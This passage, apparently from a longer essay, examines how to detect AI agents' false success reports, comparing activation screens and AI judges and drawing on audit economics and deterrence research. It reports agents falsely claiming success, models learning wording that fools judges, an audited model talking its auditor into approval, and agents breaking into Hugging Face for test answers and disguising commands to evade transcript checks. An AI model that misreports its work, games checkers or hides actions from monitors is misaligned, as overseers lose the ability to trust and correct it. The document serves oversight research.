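A screen built only from successful runs avoids that cost. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built one from a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it works. They recorded these numbers just before each step of 64 successful customer-service runs and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each. They then scored every step of a new run by its distance from normal:

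z = √( average of ((h − μ) / σ)² )

Here h is an activation in the new run, and the average is over all activations at that step. The run's score is the score of its most unusual step. As in the Jones model, the researchers estimated what was normal and measured departures from it.

This method reached an AUROC of 0.79 for separating failed runs from successful ones. Transcript length alone reached 0.64, and comparing the text with that of successful runs reached only 0.55. Length was a warning sign in airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer, but not in retail tasks, where their transcripts were slightly shorter. The text comparison had scored 0.81 when a different model played the customer, so its accuracy depended partly on which model filled that role.

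Usually only someone who runs the model can use the method, because it requires access to the model's activations, and most of the evidence for it comes from small, older Llama models. Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect all failed runs, including those in which the agent openly gave up. When they kept only failures with no tool errors, the AUROC fell to 0.62.

### Why AI judges did badly

None of the five AI judges that Advani tested passed 0.65, whatever instructions they had and whichever parts of the transcript they saw.

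| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | Only requests and tool records | Full task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

Giving the judges a checklist, or telling them to go through the transcript turn by turn, did not help much. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, did no better than the others.

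Confident wording misled the judges in failed runs, where they rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success. Their AUROCs for separating the two groups were between 0.18 and 0.30, whereas a judge that recognised every failure would rate both groups about equally and score near 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated transcripts with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than those with admissions of failure.

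The AppWorld runs had no closing messages, and the best judge scored only 0.54. Advani concluded that judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success. But this test, too, contained only failed runs, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5, and the 0.54 proves little. Judges that scored well below 0.5, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.27 to 0.37, were clearly misled.

Advani also reports that by flagging 10 percent of runs, the classifier caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. But the published percentages imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of runs in the classifier's test and almost half in the judge's, so the judge could have caught at most about 21 percent of them by flagging 10 percent of runs. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. It was 0.83 for the classifier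 and 0.64 for the judge.

### Newer judges

These judges are now old, and later tests give a mixed picture.

| Work judged | Judge | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in coding reports (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, detailed instructions | 13% | 2% |
| Long computer tasks (Lù and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 with tools | 10% | 28% |
| Long computer tasks (Lù and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 25% | 23% |
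| Code changes (Li) | GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |
| Code changes (Li) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| Customer service (Li) | GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 79% |
| Customer service (Li) | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 19% |

Yang and colleagues gave the judge the easiest kind of decision, because it could compare each claim with the record. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people working on computers, typically more than a hundred steps long. They created failures by pairing a recording with the instructions for a slightly different task. In one, the user wanted a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed a pentagon. The figures in the table come from the harder tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 80.9 percent on good and bad work when it could search the recording with tools, and 68.6 percent when it received everything at once.

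Judges have done better on phone tasks, which are usually shorter. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs, and the best judge on each benchmark was right about 88 to 95 percent of the time. Some judges relied mainly on the last screen and missed evidence from earlier steps.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave judges a description of a software problem and an agent's code change, then compared their verdicts with test results. The judges accepted many changes that failed the tests. Some of these may have been correct, since another model's verdict contradicted the test result for 23 percent of the failed changes that most judges had accepted.

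Li also tested the effect of the closing message by showing each judge the same code change with the agent's own message, with a message about a different problem, and with no message. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of bad work the judges accepted by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Li's judges were newer than Advani's and could examine the code, so the two results don't contradict each other. Confident wording may matter less when a judge can examine the work itself.

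Judges can also be too strict. In customer service, GPT-6 Sol rejected 79 percent of successful conversations, partly because agents had used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which broke a rule but didn't count as a failure in the benchmark. One agent broke this rule much more often than the other, so GPT-6 Sol gave the higher rating to the agent that did worse in retail tasks.

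Judges were more likely to accept bad code from better agents. Among 35 agents, the correlation averaged 0.82 between an agent's success rate and how often judges accepted its failures, relative to other agents' failures on the same tasks. A judge tested on this year's agents may therefore be too lenient on next year's better ones.

A judge that can inspect the end state has less need to rely on appearances. In a case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two judges accepted the agent's claim of success, but a checker that inspected the machine's files found the extra clips.

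### When false reports are rare

Suppose the invented company has a screen that catches 80 percent of false reports and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. The screen's usefulness depends on how many of the 10,000 reports are false.

| | 400 false reports | 20 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 320 | 16 |
| True reports flagged | 960 | 998 |
| Share of flagged reports that are false | 25% | 1.6% |
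| Cost of checking every flagged report at $30 | $38,400 | $30,420 |
| Cost per false report found | $120 | $1,901 |
| Cost per false report found by random checks | $750 | $15,000 |

The screen is equally accurate in both columns. With 20 false reports, though, a person would check about 63 flagged reports for each false one, and might soon stop taking the flags seriously. Finding false reports with the screen still takes far less work than checking at random, so it is useful for deciding what to check first, but it would be a poor basis for automatically rejecting work.

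If Naagarajan and Streif's method wrongly flags 10 percent of successful runs, 25 percent of its flags would be correct when 5 percent of runs fail, and only 6 percent when 1 percent fail. A stricter threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more false successes. In Advani's data, flagging the most suspicious 20 percent of runs caught 89 percent of the false successes, and 31 percent of the flags were correct. Flagging only the most suspicious 5 percent caught 51 percent of the false successes, and 72 percent of the flags were correct.

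A small test can't show that a judge's false alarms are rare enough for its flags to be reliable. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct customer-service runs. A judge that checked every step flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of runs were faulty, barely more than half of its flags might be correct.

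A high catch rate may also be misleading. Another judge in the same experiment saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four types of fault that did not change the reply, it still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was the same with or without them. It was responding to certain kinds of request, and it flagged the correct versions just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of matching correct runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs that it flags.

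### When the test becomes known

People who know what a screen measures can change their behaviour to pass it. In 2008, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared American companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened the rules on accounts and audits after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. They found that earnings management through accruals grew until 2002 and then fell, while real earnings management, such as cutting research spending to meet a target, had been declining and then rose.

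Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found signs that companies with small profits had changed their operations to raise reported earnings. These signs included discounts to bring sales forward, and overproduction, which spreads fixed costs over more goods and lowers the reported cost of each one. A screen for unusual accruals would miss much of this.

Cohen, Dey and Lys could not show that the law caused the shift, because the scandals happened at about the same time, as did changes in the economy and in investors' attitudes. They also measured accruals with a Jones-type model, which has the weaknesses described above. But the finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that they would much rather cut spending than change an accounting assumption, which is consistent with the shift.

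An agent can learn to evade a screen even if it has no information about it. If developers reward agents for reports that pass the screen, training will favour anything that lowers the suspicion score, whether through honest reporting or different wording. Yang and colleagues warn of this and cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict what tools would return learned to add assurances of success. These raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

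Text screens are probably the easiest to evade. Advani had a model rewrite 50 honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success, leaving the recorded actions unchanged. The rewrite changed the classifier's verdict in 10 of the 50 cases and each of two AI judges' verdicts in 11 of 45. A screen that flags claims of success when the database hasn't changed is harder to evade, but an agent could learn to edit a record and then change it back. The agent would have to send the money to pass a comparison with the payment processor's record.

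Developers could therefore keep one screen out of training and use it only for monitoring. They also need random full checks to find out whether the screen still works. Suppose the screen flags 1,280 reports in January and 400 in June, after the agents have had more training. If 300 random checks each month find about 12 false reports both times, the agents have learned to avoid the screen. If the number of false reports falls from 12 to 4, the agents are probably filing fewer false reports overall, though a drop that large would occasionally happen by chance.

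## How independent the checker is

Random full checks catch false reports only if the checker finds what is wrong and is willing to say so. That depends partly on three kinds of independence, any of which can fail. Independence of mind means the checker reaches a conclusion from the evidence and doesn't defer to whoever did the work. Independence of money means the checker's pay and future work don't depend on the conclusion. Independence of method means the checker uses different tools, records and assumptions, and so tends not to make the same mistakes as the party being checked.

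A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. Price, Waterhouse failed to show independence of mind when it dropped the idea of writing to McKesson & Robbins' customers after the president objected. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder failure among 71 people who tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave. With help from AI tools, their success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, but they often accepted the tools' assessments and draft reports with little change.

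### Who chooses and pays

The best evidence on how payment affects a checker's independence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

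Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
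- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at some of the plants that were under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent ones. The last two rows of the table are for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler.

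| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particulate limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. The new rules cut false "compliant" readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported suspiciously many plants just under the limit.

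Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that the new rules did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

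The experiment introduced the reforms together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still attract business despite the repeat measurements. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it helped. But the researchers introduced it for everyone under the new rules at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

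An AI judge earns no fee, but a team whose bonus depends on how many of its agents' tasks pass has a reason to pick a lenient one. Li's tests showed that some judges accept far more bad work than others. The invented company could have someone outside the team choose the judge. It could also assign human checkers at random, pay them the same whatever they find, and have a second person repeat a fifth of their work. If it does 300 full checks a month, repeating 60 of them costs $1,800.

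### Judges that make the same mistakes

An AI checker may also miss the same errors as the agent if both are copies of one model or learned from similar data. Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to if they all miss the same errors.

A formula from survey sampling measures the loss. Suppose there are n judges and the average correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The effective number of independent judges is

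n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging the verdicts of n independent judges divides the variance of a single verdict by n. If the judges are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger, where r is the average correlation between pairs of judges. Their average is therefore as noisy as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a finding that nine AI judges carried roughly two independent votes. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective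 number was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Ghanem and Al-Bander give the correlation as 0.44 because they worked backwards from the rounded figure of two votes. Kohli did measure 0.44, but on a different test, in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

At a correlation of 0.391 between judges, even an unlimited number of them would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391), so three independent judges of the same quality would provide more.

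The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the sentence pairs. If the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when the judges agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. The highest correlation in the panel, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. By a rougher estimate, ten people answering the same questions would be equivalent to about four to six independent votes.

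These models are no longer the newest, and classifying sentences differs from checking an agent's work. People also disagreed about many of the pairs, so some answers counted as shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) later found a similar, slightly smaller loss. Its ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. Using different models did make the votes more independent. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

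### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander write that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no property of people and money. They propose grading an audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the checker | What it shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators check their own work | The same model, instructions and tools | The agent |
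| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools or hosting, but not the same version of the model | The company running the agent, or its provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone saves them |
| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component, or the checker is a fixed program | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

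If the model behind the agent or the checker is secret, the audit gets at most 1 on the second scale. The overall grade is the lowest of the grades on the three scales, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 overall if it runs the agent's own model on the agent's account of events. The argument for this rule is that someone who wants undeserved approval needs to exploit only one weakness.

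The overall grade, which is the lowest of the three, can still be a poor guide to how much an audit finds. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with the best grades for components and evidence (1, 3, 3) catches at least 51.6 percent of each type of fault. An audit graded 2 on every scale catches as little as 45.8 percent of some types, though its overall grade is higher. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

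None of the grades shows what a record covers. A log can be impossible to alter and still contain only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask for a separate statement with every important record, saying whether the observation finished, what set of items it came from, and what the checker left out and why. They give the example of a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because the records, though genuine, might have covered only part of the page. For 74 of these, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit.

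By one estimate, a conventional internal audit of an agent finds only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle see. The estimate is calculated from assumed values, not measured. It assumes that the agent misses 10 percent of faults, and that in 90 percent of those cases the cause would also fool a checker from the same model family. Such a checker would catch only 9.9 percent of the faults the agent missed. The estimate also assumes that the internal team reports 60 percent of what the checker catches, and 0.6 × 9.9 percent is 5.9 percent. With other plausible values for the 90 and 60 percent figures, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent.

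In the same model, the internal audit finds none of the faults in two of the four types, whatever those values are. One of these types is an operator rewriting the log afterwards. The model assumes that such faults leave no trace in a log the operator can edit. That seems reasonable, but it means the result follows from an assumption and not from a measurement.

### When the agent can argue back

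A checker that notices a problem may still be persuaded to drop it. Krishnan tested this in a simulation described in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Strange Loop Canon). One AI model made a decision, such as approving a purchase or certifying another model for release, and a second model audited it. In each of the 150 cases, the first model had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a private first verdict, the audited model could usually reply, and the auditor then gave its final verdict.

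In one case, a model passed its overall test but did badly on support for small businesses. The auditor objected that the evidence didn't settle whether this weakness mattered. The audited model agreed, but argued that certifying the model was reasonable if the company disclosed the weakness and ran more tests later.

The auditor changed an unfavourable first verdict to "compliant" in about one case in eight, without any new evidence from the audited model. When the audited model could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence reduced the rate from 12 to 4 percent.

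The comparison has only 25 cases, but if the true rate there had also been 12 percent, a clean result would have had only about a 4 percent chance. A more serious limit is that the count includes verdicts of "compliant with caveats", which may be sensible for borderline cases. Krishnan also acknowledges that a good argument can justify a change of mind without new evidence. The essay doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether stronger auditors would be harder to persuade.

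To limit the problem, Krishnan suggests that once an auditor objects that a requirement lacks support, it may approve the decision only if it receives evidence for that requirement, or drops the requirement and explains why. The failures that remained after adding the reminder mostly occurred when the audited model could see the auditor's full reasoning. A company could therefore let an agent submit missing evidence but hide the checker's reasoning from it. This would also protect judges that confident wording can mislead, though agents would find it harder to correct a checker's misunderstanding.

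### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators assess models and safety practices, not individual reports by agents, but their independence depends on the same things.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company would give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially, but it supplies the six METR staff with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

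Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Their only source was Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can influence a review without being used, because reviewers may soften a finding to make sure it is published.

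OpenAI chose four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its rules also cover disclosing conflicts of interest. The groups' access is narrower and shorter than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people.

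Apollo also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. If Apollo had not been free to say this, readers could have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but considered the four evaluator groups credible and their work valuable.

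Each company still picked its own evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did under the old rules. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Auditors must avoid even the appearance of a conflict because outsiders can't see whether one has affected the work. METR's ties don't prove that it has softened any finding. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's first scale, neither arrangement could reach 3, which requires a third party to appoint and pay the evaluator.

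### When a weaker checker is better

A checker chosen for being different from the agent may also be less accurate. In Kohli's experiment, the best single judge beat the panel of nine by 6.5 percentage points on one of the other question sets and by 2.5 on another, because less accurate judges outvoted it. If the strongest model available is also the one behind the agent, a company that insists on a different model gets a weaker checker.

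The formula for the effective number of judges can't settle this, because it treats all judges as equally good. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a related formula for two parties of different skill. If the agent overlooks a share a of faults, the checker overlooks a share b, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both overlook a fault is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's 10,000 monthly tasks contain a trap, and the agent overlooks the trap in 100 of them and falsely reports success. A skilled checker from the same model family would also overlook 10 percent of the traps, and its misses correlate with the agent's at 0.8. The chance that both overlook a trap is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.09, or 8.2 percent. That is 82 of the 1,000 tasks, so the checker passes 82 of the 100 false reports. The table compares this checker with other invented ones.

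| Checker | Traps it overlooks | Correlation with the agent | False reports it passes, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, same family | 10% | 0.8 | 82 |
| Weaker, very different | 30% | 0.1 | 44 |
| Much weaker, very different | 50% | 0.1 | 65 |
| Skilled, partly different | 10% | 0.4 | 46 |

Being different from the agent matters more than skill here because the checker only needs to catch what the agent missed. A checker whose misses were unrelated to the agent's would let through fewer false reports than the skilled one from the same family, even if it overlooked four traps in five. But if the skilled checker's correlation with the agent were below about 0.38, it would let through fewer than the checker that overlooks 30 percent. Kohli's models from different families had an average correlation of 0.39, so a strong model from another company might do about as well as a much weaker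 but very different checker.

Adding more checkers from the agent's own model family may or may not help much. Suppose each checker misses 10 percent of faults and the correlation between any two is 0.44. If there are some faults that every checker misses, all nine checkers in a group of nine will still miss 4.6 percent. If faults instead range gradually from easy to hard to catch, all nine will miss only 0.9 percent. A company has to test at least three checkers together to tell these cases apart, because testing two at a time gives the same results in both.

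To measure these correlations, the company has to plant known faults and record which ones the agent and each checker miss. It should also include sound work to measure false alarms, which the formula ignores. Suppose the skilled checker from the agent's family wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,900 true reports, and the weaker, different one wrongly flags 5 percent. The weaker checker catches 38 more false reports, but at $30 for each flagged report, the company spends about $13,000 more on full checks. That is roughly $340 for each additional false report caught, which is too much for an average $200 task but very little for a report that last night's backup works.

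## Whether the prospect of checks makes reports more honest

People may file fewer false reports if they expect someone to check their reports. Economists call this deterrence, and the standard theory of it comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. According to the 1974 reprint of Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. Someone with ordinary motives may therefore break a rule because they have more to gain or less to lose than other people.

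Suppose a false report gains its author g if nobody catches it. A checker catches it with probability p, and the author then loses the gain and pays a penalty F. If an honest report earns nothing, a false one earns on average

(1 − p)g − pF

This is zero or less when

p ≥ g / (g + F)

If the gain from an uncaught false report (g) is 1 and the penalty for a caught one (F) is 9, a false report has no expected gain once the chance of getting caught reaches 1 in 10. Checking one report in ten at random is enough, provided that a check always reveals a false report. If checks miss half of the false reports, the company has to check one in five. In Becker's own formula, offenders keep the gain even when caught, so the threshold is g / F, or 1 in 9 here.

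Rewarding honest admissions of failure reduces the checking needed. If an admission earns r, the threshold falls to (g − r) / (g + F). When r is 0.5, the threshold is 1 in 20.

A heavier penalty also allows fewer checks. With F at 99, the invented company could check 1 percent of its 10,000 monthly reports instead of 10 percent, and spend $3,000 instead of $30,000. Becker showed that rare checks with very heavy penalties are the cheapest policy if offenders care only about their average payoff. But many judges believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh. A heavy penalty does more harm when the checker wrongly flags a true report.

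The checker can also save money by choosing which reports to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses agreements in which only one side knows how much it has, unless somebody pays to find out. In a simple loan, for example, a borrower owes $100 and only the borrower knows the business's income. If the borrower pays the $100, the lender doesn't need to inspect the books. If the borrower claims to have only $60, the lender inspects them and takes whatever is there, so a borrower with $150 gains nothing by lying. For AI agents, the equivalent is to check claims of success, because those are usually the ones that earn a reward. If admissions of failure also earn a reward, some of them need checking too.

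### Unpredictable checks and the temptation to stop

The threshold applies to each report separately. If the company checks every tenth report, an agent that can count the reports can predict which one will be checked and which nine won't. Choosing reports at random gives each one the same 10 percent chance of a check.

An agent may also avoid checks through what it writes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied statements about how much each part of a question had influenced a model's answer. A checker can test such a statement by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes, but has the resources to test only some parts. If the checker concentrates on the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid tests by calling no part important. An untested statement loses no points, but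 even an accurate one loses a few when tested, because a handful of trials measures influence only roughly.

When its statements affected which tests were run, a simulated agent that maximised its score reported 36.9 percent of the influential parts as having no influence. It reported everything accurately when the tests were chosen independently of its statements. Choosing a tenth of the tests this way made about 98 percent of its statements accurate. A company that checks only the most impressive claims similarly gives agents a reason to claim less, so it should also check some reports chosen regardless of their contents.

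If checks deter all false reports, every check comes back clean, and the company is tempted to stop checking to save money. Once it stops, there is again an advantage in reporting falsely.

Suppose a check costs $30 and saves the company $200 if it finds a false report. Checking pays for itself only if at least 15 percent of reports are false (30 / 200). If the company checks only when this pays, and its agents respond as Becker's offenders do, the share of false reports settles at about 15 percent. Checks and undetected false reports together cost about $300,000 a month. If the company instead commits to checking slightly more than one report in ten, it spends about $30,000 a month and receives no false reports.

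*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) assumes this kind of commitment, in which the checker fixes the rule for choosing audits before people choose what to report. The rule can allow for more audits when the overall pattern of reports changes, as long as the checker has fixed that response in advance too.

The company should not judge its checks by how much money they recover. At the original rate of 100 false reports in 10,000, a random check recovers just $2 on average, so a manager who looked only at that figure would cancel the programme.

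### Roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the prospect of an audit deters corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Each village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, every village in the study learned before building began that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

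To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten samples from each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so the team built four short roads of its own to measure the normal loss.

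Missing spending averaged 27.7 percent in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 percent in those that expected one. If audits had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The gap was slightly larger and less likely to arise by chance when Olken included smaller works such as drains and walls.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement, because most villages had not yet had their audit when the engineers measured the roads. Villages that had an audit during construction did no better than the rest.

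Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even though an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which could rarely prove theft. In Becker's terms, the chance of a penalty was much lower than the chance of an audit. Audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimated that it fell to about 6 percent there.

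Officials may also have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. In villages that expected an audit, the gap between officials' relatives and other villagers in the chance of getting paid work on the road was 8 percentage points wider than in other villages, and 14 points wider for relatives of the project's head. Only about 30 percent of households had such work. Villagers with many other social ties did not gain in the same way, which makes favouritism a more likely explanation than relatives being more reliable workers.

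Olken also tried having ordinary villagers do the checking, by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but total missing spending hardly changed. Less money went missing from wages, which workers at the meetings could claim for themselves, but no less went missing from materials. A company that relies on users to report agents' errors might likewise hear mostly about errors that hurt those users.

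Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suspected that a lower audit rate might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment compared only rates of 4 and 100 percent.

### What counts as a penalty for an agent

Village heads feared for their reputation and their next election. An agent has neither, which suggests that checks can deter it only through training. A penalty presumably works only if it changes later behaviour, or if someone expects it and wants to avoid it. A released model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed while it is working, so catching one false report does not make the next less likely.

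In training, the penalty is a lower reward, which makes the penalised behaviour rarer even if the agent doesn't foresee the penalty. If a grader checks attempts at random over thousands of tasks, false claims receive a lower reward on average, and the same threshold applies as for people.

Developers can still penalize false reports after a model's release when they train new versions, which they often do to correct faults that users have found. But this helps only if the user's findings reach the developer, and the effect comes months later in a different model. Developers can also lose customers, because a company that finds many false reports can switch to a competitor's agents.

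Released models probably also respond to the prospect of checks. Zhang and colleagues asked five commercial models to choose among several statements about what had influenced an answer. When a table listed the expected score for each statement, the models nearly always hid influences under a checking rule that rewarded hiding them and told the truth under one that rewarded truth. They adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule. A company might therefore get more honest reports by telling its agents the penalty for a false report than by announcing that it does checks, though following a table of scores is different from responding to the threat of a penalty.

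Expecting a check can also make agents hide things. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Hochberg (2026) recounts in *Fixed or just hidden?* that agents wrongly believed the test's scorer would inspect their transcripts and looked for ways to doctor them. They disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI saw no sign that these efforts had altered the logs its own monitors used.

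The invented company could test the effect on its own agents by telling a random half of them that it checks one report in ten. If 10 percent of reports are normally false, the company would need about 430 full checks in each group, costing about $26,000 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 5 percent. If only 1 percent are normally false, it would need about 4,700 checks in each group, costing about $280,000 in total, for the same chance of detecting a fall to 0.5 percent.

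### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

After OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that tasks were impossible, the model deceived users much less often than o3 had. But in OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models claimed to have done a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs. Including cases where the models didn't disclose gaps, they misled the user in 93.6 percent of those runs.

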